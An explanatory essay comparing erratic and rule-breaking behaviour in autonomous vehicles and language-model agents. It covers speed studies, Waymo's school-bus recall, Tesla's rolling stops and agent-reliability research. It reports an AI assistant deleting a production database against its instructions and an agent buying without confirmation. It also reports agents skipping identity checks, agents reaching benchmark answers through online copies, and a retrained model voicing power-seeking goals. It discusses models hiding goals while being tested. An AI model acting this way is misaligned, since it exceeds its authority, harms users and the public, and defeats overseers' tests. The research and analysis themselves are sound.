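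The silly rule gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders, a skill they could also use to enforce the important rule. But even a correct punishment reduced the group's total reward by a net 20 points, and the group earned more with the silly rule than without it only in the middle of training. This advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

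A similar effect could occur in the warehouse. Suppose robots had to stop at every crossing, even an empty one, and carts were present at only five of a robot's 100 crossings each day. Stopping at the other 95 would protect nobody, but it would give people 95 more chances to see that the robot obeys traffic rules. A robot that always skipped those stops would be predictable and would endanger nobody directly, but people would have only five crossings a day from which to judge it, all of them places where a mistake could hurt someone.

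That evidence is useful only if a robot's stops at empty crossings are related to its stops at occupied ones. Köster and colleagues' agents could not tell the silly rule from the important one until they learned about the poison, so practice with one carried over to the other. A robot's software might handle the two kinds of crossing separately, in which case perfect stops at empty crossings would give drivers false confidence that the robot would yield to a cart.

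A breach that draws a quick response can show that enforcement works, so the simulation isn't evidence that every breach destroys information. Agents in the two-rule populations often broke the silly rule at first and learned from the punishments that followed. The researchers also supplied the rules and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, whereas a driver who reports Robot B may get no reward.

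A breach does more harm when nobody corrects it, especially if a newcomer sees it. Suppose a new employee would expect to see a robot get away with ignoring a rule on 10% of first days in a strict warehouse and 50% in a lax one. Seeing Robot B do so on the first day multiplies the employee's odds that the warehouse is lax rather than strict by five. Robot B's tenth breach changes those odds much less, because by then the employee knows that this robot never stops and may have heard that managers have made an exception for it. The loss of information therefore mostly affects new people, and it would keep recurring in a warehouse with high staff turnover.

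## What does road traffic show?

A new employee at the warehouse soon learns that Robot B never stops. But on a public road, people meet most cars once, for a few seconds, and can't learn how each one behaves. They have to rely on the law, what drivers usually do and what they can see, and these can conflict. Where the speed limit is 55 mph and most drivers do 65, a driver who keeps to 55 obeys the law but may surprise the drivers behind.

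### Speed, or differences in speed?

In a 1964 study by David Solomon, drivers near the average speed crashed least often, and the crash rate rose in a U-shaped curve for drivers well above or below it. The study covered 10,000 drivers on 600 miles of rural highway, according to FHWA, the US highway agency. Solomon took the speeds of crashed vehicles from accident records and compared them with the speeds of ordinary traffic at representative sites.

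In 1985, the economist Charles Lave compared US states and found that their death rates were strongly related to the variance of speeds, which measures how widely speeds spread around the average. He found no detectable relationship with average speed. SENSE (1998), a campaign against photo radar, quotes his conclusion: "Variance kills, not speed." Lave reasoned that drivers overtake more when their speeds differ more, which gives them more chances to collide. If he was right, a driver who speeds with everyone else may be safer than one who is alone in keeping to the limit.

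Errors in the recorded crash speeds alone could have produced Solomon's U. Suppose that 10% of drivers are slow, 80% are average and 10% are fast, and that all are equally likely to crash. Of 100 drivers who crash, 10 will be slow, 80 average and 10 fast. If errors in the accident records move 10 of the average drivers to the slow group and 10 to the fast group, the counts become 20, 60 and 20. Slow and fast drivers then seem more than two and a half times as likely to crash as average ones.

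Some of the slow drivers were probably also turning off the road or had just pulled onto it, so the turn may explain both the low speed and the crash. A column in the Bainbridge Review, a local newspaper, quotes later studies that found no extra risk for slower drivers. According to the column, the fatality rate in Solomon's crashes was 22 times as high for the fastest drivers as for the slowest.

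Lave's comparison has a different weakness, which is that speed variance could predict deaths even if differing from other drivers put nobody in danger. Suppose that each driver's risk of a fatal crash depends only on that driver's own speed, and rises with its fourth power. On one road, everyone drives at 60 mph. On another, half drive at 50 and half at 70. The average speed is the same, but the second road has 17% more fatal crashes, because the fast drivers add more risk than the slow ones remove. Figures for whole states are consistent with both this explanation and Lave's. The national 55 mph limit may also have kept the states' average speeds too similar for an effect of average speed to show.

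Neither study measured what drivers expected. A tractor is much slower than the traffic around it, but drivers who see it can allow for that. A car travelling at the average speed can still brake without warning.

### Cars that other drivers hit from behind

A driverless car could obey every traffic law and still brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. Most of the data on this come from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

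That share, 62%, seems high, but it would be high for any car that rarely caused other kinds of crash. A better measure is how often other drivers hit Waymos per mile. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's rates with police records for human drivers in the same areas. These are the rates per million miles for rear-end crashes between two vehicles:

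| | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hit the vehicle in front** | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| **Took a hit from behind** | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

The two human rates are equal because each of these crashes has one driver who hits and one who is hit. Over the 50 million miles Waymo drove, human drivers would have been hit from behind about 22 times, and Waymos were hit 13 times. The interval for the ratio just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that other drivers hit Waymos unusually often.

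The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars and the human drivers probably drove on different kinds of road. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The study also excluded freeways, which Waymo has since begun to use. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, more than five times the distance in the study.

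Unexpected braking could explain some of the 48 hits in the later crash reports, but probably not most of them. The Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of them and in a line of stopped cars in another. It was moving in 13, yielding in six, and had stopped for a passenger in four. Understanding AI found a couple of crashes in which the car may have braked for no reason. One Waymo stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights.

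Teoh and colleagues' judgements also suggest that the driverless car is sometimes at fault. They thought it was, or might have been, the main contributor to seven of 53 front-to-rear crashes across all companies. It hit the vehicle ahead in only three of the 53, so in at least four of the seven it may have been the main contributor without doing so.

Too much caution can also break a norm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Drivers are not supposed to stop there, and someone coming up the ramp has little time to notice a stopped car. Four vehicles got around it safely. A fifth swung out and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

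### Measuring surprise in traffic

Crash reports rarely show what the driver behind expected. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) tried to calculate it from recordings in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. All three work at Waymo, whose cars record the traffic around them. Instead of a human observer, they used a neural network trained on real traffic to forecast where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The forecast gives a probability for each route the vehicle might take and a spread of likely positions along it.

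Two of their measures compare a vehicle's position with a forecast from a second or so earlier:

- **Surprisal** is calculated as it would be for a cart driver, but with the forecast's probability in place of the driver's.
- **Residual Information** is the logarithm of the most likely outcome's probability divided by the actual outcome's probability. It is zero whenever the most likely outcome occurs.

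The other two compare an old forecast and a new one about the same future moment:

- **Bayesian surprise** is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two forecasts.
- **Antithesis** is calculated in the same way but includes only outcomes that seemed unlikely in the old forecast and have since become more likely.

Suppose that a driver is following a car towards a junction. The forecast gives it a 49% chance of going straight on, a 49% chance of turning right and a 2% chance of stopping dead. The car then starts either to turn or to stop, and the new forecast gives that outcome 98% and the other two 1% each. The measures, in bits, are:

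| | Car turns right | Car stops dead |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprisal** | 1.03 | 5.64 |
| **Residual Information** | 0 | 4.61 |
| **Bayesian surprise** | 0.91 | 5.39 |
| **Antithesis** | 0 | 5.50 |

The turn gave the driver information, but it was one of two things the driver was ready for. Only Residual Information and Antithesis assign it zero surprise, so they are good at picking out startling events but poor at measuring unpredictability. Robot C's choice among four equally likely lanes would always have a Residual Information of zero, even though no driver could have predicted it.

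Antithesis can also detect surprise earlier because it compares forecasts. Hard braking changes the forecast of where a car will be before it has changed the car's position much.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two recorded incidents. In one, a car cut in front of another, and in the other, a car stopped abruptly while turning right. They didn't ask the drivers what they had expected, and the predictions of a network trained on data from Waymo's sensors may differ from what a person in the car behind would expect. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, came a little closer to human judgement. They measured how much a driverless car could surprise others, and their scores correlated at over 0.82 with those of a model trained on people's preferences. But they were looking for scenes with a lot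 of interaction between road users, which is not quite the same as surprise.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes adding predictability to a car-safety standard and measuring it partly by how far a car's path departs from human driving data. That measures conformity to common practice, so if most drivers roll through a stop sign, a car that stops there, as the law requires, would score worse.

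### What surprise costs in time

Surprise is dangerous on the road largely because it delays people's responses. In an influential 2000 paper, Marc Green estimated that drivers respond to an expected event in about 0.7 seconds and to a surprising one in about 1.5 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 35 feet in the extra 0.8 seconds.

Fixed times like these are hard to apply outside a laboratory because it is often unclear when to start timing. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane does not become a hazard at any single moment. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues start timing when the first surprising evidence appears. In their model, the driver starts out expecting something, such as that the other car will stay in its lane. Evidence against this expectation accumulates until the driver abandons it and acts. The researchers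 fitted a simple version of the model to real crashes and near crashes.

The model may explain why people can be slow to recognize a norm violation. Most drivers stay in their lanes, so it takes more evidence to convince someone that this one won't. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar delay in drivers who face an oncoming car. They see the danger but wait before responding, and when they respond depends partly on how uncertain they are. Waiting is often sensible, because the other driver may steer back.

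### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla gave some of its cars a function that broke a traffic rule on purpose. The cars were testing Full Self-Driving (Beta), which steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision. Tesla described the function to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). It let a car roll through an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. All of these conditions had to hold:

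- The owner had enabled the function, and the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.
- The car had sufficient visibility and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla's engineers could predict the behaviour exactly, and an owner who had turned the function on could learn to expect it. People outside the car couldn't tell whether it was on, although anyone used to human drivers rolling through stop signs might not have been very surprised. The people most at risk were those the car failed to detect. The conditions didn't protect them, whereas a full stop would have given everyone more time to notice the mistake.

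The violation was easy to correct because Tesla had written it as a separate function. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function through a software update, in a recall that covered 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as proactive. The function had been in use for 15 months by the time of the recall, so even a violation with a written list of conditions can last a long time if nobody makes the company remove it.

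### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but did not stay stopped. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat to intervene. The car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near students getting off, and continued down the other side.

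Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a courtesy feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new release, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the path, despite the rule that cars must wait to protect children.

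The bus driver and the students could not have foreseen this because they couldn't see the car's calculation, just as a cart driver can't see Robot D's battery level. The initial stop probably made things worse, since a child who sees a car stop has good reason to think it will stay there. Waymo's engineers, who had the software, did not foresee the behaviour either. They found it in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses.

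Once Waymo knew the cause, it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and it filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A fault in shared software can make thousands of cars repeat the same mistake, but a company can also correct them all in less than two weeks, which nobody could do with 3,000 human drivers.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the autumn in which Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) reports that, according to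 the district's police chief, Waymo declined.

By late January, Austin's count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). In Atlanta, where schools had recorded nine violations, the district urged its bus drivers to be extra careful. The bus drivers were in the same position as the cart drivers who brake for Robot B, but they also had to protect children who might not know about the problem.

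At least one later violation had a different cause, a human error that correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

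In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This could be true even if the update had greatly reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymos met stopped school buses in each period.

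### When breaking the rule is right

Suppose that a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line that drivers may not cross. A driverless car that waits behind it obeys the law but could hold up traffic for an hour. Many human drivers would check for oncoming vehicles and go around. (Some traffic codes allow this, in which case nobody breaks a rule.)

Yehia and colleagues consider a violation legitimate only if it is the smallest breach that would prevent real harm and no permitted action would work as well. Crossing the line slowly with a clear view ahead could pass this test if the queue were trapping an ambulance. It would be harder to justify if waiting meant a delay of only a minute. Tesla's rolling stops fail because a full stop takes a few seconds and harms nobody. Passing the school buses also fails, because the cars could have waited.

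Common practice is a weaker justification for breaking a traffic rule. One Waymo was hit while stopped in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful or, instead, "would a taxi stop here?" If taxis often do, other drivers are more likely to expect it, but the stop may still put them in danger.

Cautious rules need exceptions too. In November 2025, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying still after a crash is usually right, because moving can make an injury worse. In 2023, a driverless car from Cruise pulled over after a collision and dragged a woman about 20 feet beneath it. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move because of that incident. Whether a car should move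 depends on where the injured person is, so a fixed rule to stay or to move will sometimes do harm.

A justified violation can also surprise people. The driver behind the Waymo can see the broken-down van and will probably expect the car to pull out. An oncoming driver rounding a bend may see only a car on the wrong side of the line. The car should wait until oncoming drivers can see the van too, then signal and pull out slowly. Waiting could not have helped with the exception that sent Waymos past school buses, because that exception depended on a calculation that nobody outside the car could see.

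## Do language-model agents fail consistently or erratically?

The fault that sent Waymos past school buses could recur in thousands of cars because they all ran the same software. An agent based on a language model is less regular because it usually picks each piece of its output at random from several likely ones, so two runs of the same request can diverge early and end differently. If such an agent fails on two tasks in five, its user needs to know whether it always fails on the same tasks or could fail on any of them. Two research teams addressed this question in 2026 but defined consistency differently.

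### Running the same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first was GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. They used 165 of its questions, which require skills such as web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The second was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used its airline tasks, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds, but kept only 26 of the 50 because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

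They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs get the same result, use similar actions, take them in the same order and consume similar resources.
- **Robustness** covers whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
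- **Predictability** covers how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success, with three different scores.
- **Safety** covers how often the agent breaks set constraints and how much harm the breaches could do.

Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs had the same result, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time and scores 1, while the other solves every task in three runs out of five and scores 0.04. Like the doctor whose AI system erred only on children, the first agent's user can learn which tasks not to give it.

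An agent that always fails also scores 1, because p is 0 and (0 − 1)² is 1. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, which ties for the highest. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Part of the reason may also be that a model that can't do a task will fail at it every time.

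Capable agents were often erratic. GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of GAIA tasks right, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Its outcome consistency was 0.60, which means that it succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on only about 37% to 59% of tasks. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, perhaps because it gives them fewer ways to do a task. Across runs, agents tended to take the same kinds of action but in a different order.

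These figures may understate how much the agents vary when people leave the random choice of words on. The researchers turned it off where they could, so the remaining variation came from small numerical differences in how the computers ran the model. The reasoning models did not allow this, so the differences between them and the other models partly reflect the change in settings.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes two problems that the team also had to fix. An early version of the consistency formula gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same result, until readers spotted the mistake. The researchers also discovered that agents could reach GAIA's answers, often by browsing to online copies, which would make an agent look both accurate and consistent. They blocked the routes they found.

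### Can an agent's confidence warn its user?

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean whether an agent's own confidence forecasts its success, whereas the sense used for cart drivers and pilots depends on what a person can foresee.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped tasks with similar ratings into bins and computed

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

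Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total. If an agent gives every task 90% confidence and succeeds on 55% of them, its calibration is 0.65.

A separate score, discrimination, is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

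Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Averaged over both benchmarks, the most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker has an accuracy of 80.0% but a discrimination score of 0.54, which is barely above the 0.5 expected from chance and tied for the lowest among the 15 agents.

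Some of the gain in calibration could result from higher accuracy. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.3 for calibration if it succeeded on 20% of them and 0.9 if it succeeded on 80%, although it would be no better at recognising its own failures.

Accurate ratings would also leave much of the user's problem unsolved. The agent rates itself after it has finished, when it may already have sent the refund. The ratings cover only whether it succeeded, and a user may care more about what it does when it fails.

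The metric closest to a violation rate is compliance:

compliance = tasks without a violation / all tasks

A language model, GPT-4o, checked each log against a list of constraints. For the airline, these included verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. On the tracker, average compliance ranges from 0.67 for the least accurate agent to 0.99 for the most accurate, and the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Language models can make mistakes as judges, but the difference is large.

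Over the same 24 months, agents' consistency improved much less than their compliance with these rules. This suggests that breaking norms and behaving erratically are separate faults.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Outcome consistency records only success or failure, so an agent that gave five different wrong answers in five runs would score 1, the same as one that gave the same wrong answer every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these two agents in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

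Their method splits an agent's error into two parts. Let y be the correct output, f the agent's output on one run and f̄ its average output over many runs. Then

f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the runs gives

average of (f − y)² = average of (f − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

or

error = variance + bias²

The squaring also produces a cross term, 2(f − f̄)(f̄ − y), but this averages to zero because f is above and below its own average by equal amounts. Bias is the agent's consistent mistake, and variance is how much its runs differ from one another. The measure that Hägele and colleagues care about is the share of error due to variance:

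error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

To apply this to a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a row of ones and zeros. If the options are A, B and C, answer A is (1, 0, 0). Adding the squared differences in the three positions gives each wrong answer an error of 2 and each right answer an error of 0. Suppose that A is correct and four models each answer ten times:

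| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B every time** | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| **A once, B nine times** | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| **A four times, B three, C three** | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| **A nine times, B once** | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In the third row, the average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so bias² is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. Six of the ten answers are wrong, so the average error is 1.2 and the variance is 1.2 − 0.54 = 0.66.

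The paper's main results come from a version that uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of squared differences. Hägele and colleagues tried three versions and report similar patterns with each.

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

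The most robust result is that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. Among repeated attempts at one question, those with more reasoning than the median also had higher error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of the models, but this effect was much smaller.

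The effect of model size varied with the task. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

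When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. In the third row of the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.165 and error-incoherence from 0.55 to 0.23. This works for questions but rarely for actions, because an agent usually cannot repeat an action such as issuing a refund and average the results.

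Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. They don't extend this conclusion to goals that developers trained into an agent by mistake, which it could pursue very consistently.

### A large share of a small error

Critics objected that error-incoherence can be high when there is hardly any error. In the warehouse example, yielding can be counted as 1 and failing to yield as 0, with 1 as the target. Robot B never yields, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Robot D yields 90% of the time, which gives it a bias² of 0.01, a variance of 0.09 and an error-incoherence of 0.9. A robot that failed at random once in 1,000 crossings would be the safest of the three but have the worst score, 0.999.

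In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues stress that they are measuring what errors consist of, not how often they occur. They also argue that the measure is relevant to safety because an AI system's rare failures are less likely to add up to something worse if they don't serve a common goal. That is a reasonable argument about deliberate harm by a powerful system, but it offers little reassurance about accidents, since a robot can hit a cart driver without pursuing any goal.

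Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that the ratio can create a misleading trend. In the version behind the paper's main results, it is roughly

answers that differ from the model's usual answer / wrong answers

Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five of them and gets each of the others right eight times out of ten. Of its 100 answers, 60 are wrong and 10 differ from its usual answer to the question, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or 0.17. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question and gets each of the other nine right nine times out of ten. Of its 100 answers, 19 are wrong and 9 differ from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 9/19, or 0.47. The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer slightly less often, yet its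 error-incoherence is almost three times as high.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data on three families of models. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of the families. Four other measures were lower for the largest model in all three families, including how often two attempts disagreed and how often an attempt departed from the model's usual answer. Someone working with a model would notice how often its answers change, rather than what share of its errors comes from those changes. The evidence therefore suggests that larger models are more predictable, at least on questions like these.

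### Difficulty, hidden goals and mixed causes

A second dispute is about why long reasoning goes with erratic errors. Models reason for longer and make more mistakes on hard questions, so difficulty could explain both. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty, which is why comparing attempts at the same question matters. Critics answered that even this comparison leaves another explanation open. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long one could lead to any of them. The pattern would then come from the question rather than from anything going wrong as the model reasons.

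The paper does not test a mechanism, so the cause is unclear, but a user can still treat an unusually long run as a reason to check the result.

Critics also pointed out that a model hiding a wrong goal might behave well whenever anyone tested it. The researchers replied that such a model would count as biased because it would consistently bring about something its developers didn't want. The bias would appear in the model's whole record, but not necessarily in a test. An assessor who watched Robot D only with a full battery would find no bias and no variance.

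Another objection is that the measure merges failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction during a long run, fail to look up something it needed to know, or understand the situation and choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix only the first, and prompting the agent to gather information should fix only the second. These tests would show which kind of failure is most common. Hägele and colleagues describe complex incoherent behaviour in natural settings as an open problem.

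### Later models, and models trained to misbehave

Models may vary their answers for harmless reasons, such as when a question is ambiguous or they have no preference. Graham and colleagues tried to exclude these cases with 175 short questions that have clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups, separating any that a single agent could not sincerely hold together, and the researchers computed the entropy of the groups.

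The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, rarely contradicted themselves. Their average entropy was equivalent to holding 1.06 equally common positions per question, and each model kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of questions.

This is compatible with GPT-5.5's erratic results on GAIA, because an agent can have stable views on drink-driving and still lose track of its task partway through a web search. Graham and colleagues asked for opinions and advice, without tools or long chains of actions, and they switched off reasoning in most of the newer models.

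There is little evidence on the newest agents. In late November 2026, the latest models on Princeton's tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had received narrow extra training, some of it known to cause misbehaviour. One had learned to write insecure code without telling the user. Its entropy was equivalent to about 2.4 positions per question, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, it said in one answer that it sought power and influence, and in another that it wanted to make the world better and sometimes had to break rules to do so.

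Some of the badly trained agents in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments had also learned from insecure code, so such agents may both break norms and be hard to predict. General damage to the model could partly explain the unpredictability, since the insecure-code model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 94% to 78%. But other retrained models contradicted themselves more often without losing any mathematical ability. Training on politically slanted material made models less consistent, and mixing in an equal amount of ordinary material restored their consistency.

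Safety researchers often use these retrained models as stand-ins for misaligned AI. If the models are unusually erratic, they may poorly represent an agent that breaks norms consistently and on purpose.

### Why bias is not norm violation and variance is not surprise

Bias depends on the target the assessor chooses, and variance depends on repeated runs that a user may never see. Bias therefore cannot be treated as a measure of norm violation, or variance as a measure of unpredictability.

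A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question has a large bias but breaks no norm. Robot C's bias and variance depend on which target the assessor chooses. If the target is to yield, both are 0. If the target is the marked lane, its bias² and variance are both 0.75, although the rules let it take any lane.

An agent can also break a norm and still get the right result. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the database ends in the right state. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, so the outcome was fine and only the compliance score would record the breach. But someone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut.

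Norm violations can be inconsistent. An agent that skips a required check in one call out of five breaks the same rule as one that always skips it, but its behavior also varies from call to call.

Variance is also a poor guide to surprise, since Robot B has none and still surprises new drivers. A customer who contacts an airline's AI agent only once may be astonished by a reply that every other customer also received, because they have no earlier replies to compare it with. A developer who has run the same request a hundred times may know that it fails in a fifth of runs and be only mildly surprised when it does. Variation can also go unnoticed, for example when an agent looks up a customer's details in a different order but makes the same booking.

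### A deleted database and a promised refund

In 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, a company that sells coding tools, deleted a live production database. Rabanser and colleagues report that its instructions forbade this, so the deletion clearly violated a norm. It was presumably also unpredictable to the user, since people seldom leave an agent in charge of data they expect it to delete. In both respects it resembles Robot D driving through a crossing. But we can't tell from a single deletion whether the agent was regular. It may have deleted the database by chance, or some detail of the situation may have made it do so every time.

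Air Canada's chatbot broke a different kind of norm, that a company should give customers accurate information. It told a man travelling to a family funeral that he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow refunds after travel. He could not have foreseen the mistake, and he learned of it only when the airline refused to pay. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

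The chatbot may well have failed consistently. If it gave every customer the same wrong answer, it was closer to Robot B meeting a new driver, and an employee who had asked it the question once could have predicted its answer to the next customer.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, separate two questions about such incidents. One is whether the agent carried out its checks and stopped when it should have. The other is whether its actions stayed within its authority. Deleting the database exceeded the assistant's authority whether or not it skipped a check. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, seems to have failed in both ways when it made a purchase without the required confirmation.

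Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have exposed such weaknesses before release, for example by testing whether an agent still obeys a ban on deleting data when the instruction is reworded. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to incidents that had already happened and did not test the agents involved.

As Pan and colleagues point out, incidents like these can't be turned into failure rates unless someone also records how much the system was used. Replit would need to restore a copy of the database and run the same session many times to find out whether the deletion was a fluke.

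## Which is more dangerous, and in which settings?

If the Replit user had been warned that the assistant was about to delete the database, they could have revoked its access. The value of such a warning depends on how often an agent misbehaves, how much harm it does and what people can do about it. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

### What is a warning worth?

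Suppose a robot deviates in a share p of encounters, meaning it does something its partner would want to guard against, whether or not it breaks a norm. A deviation causes a loss L if the partner isn't on guard. Guarding, for instance by braking, prevents that whole loss but causes a loss g each time.

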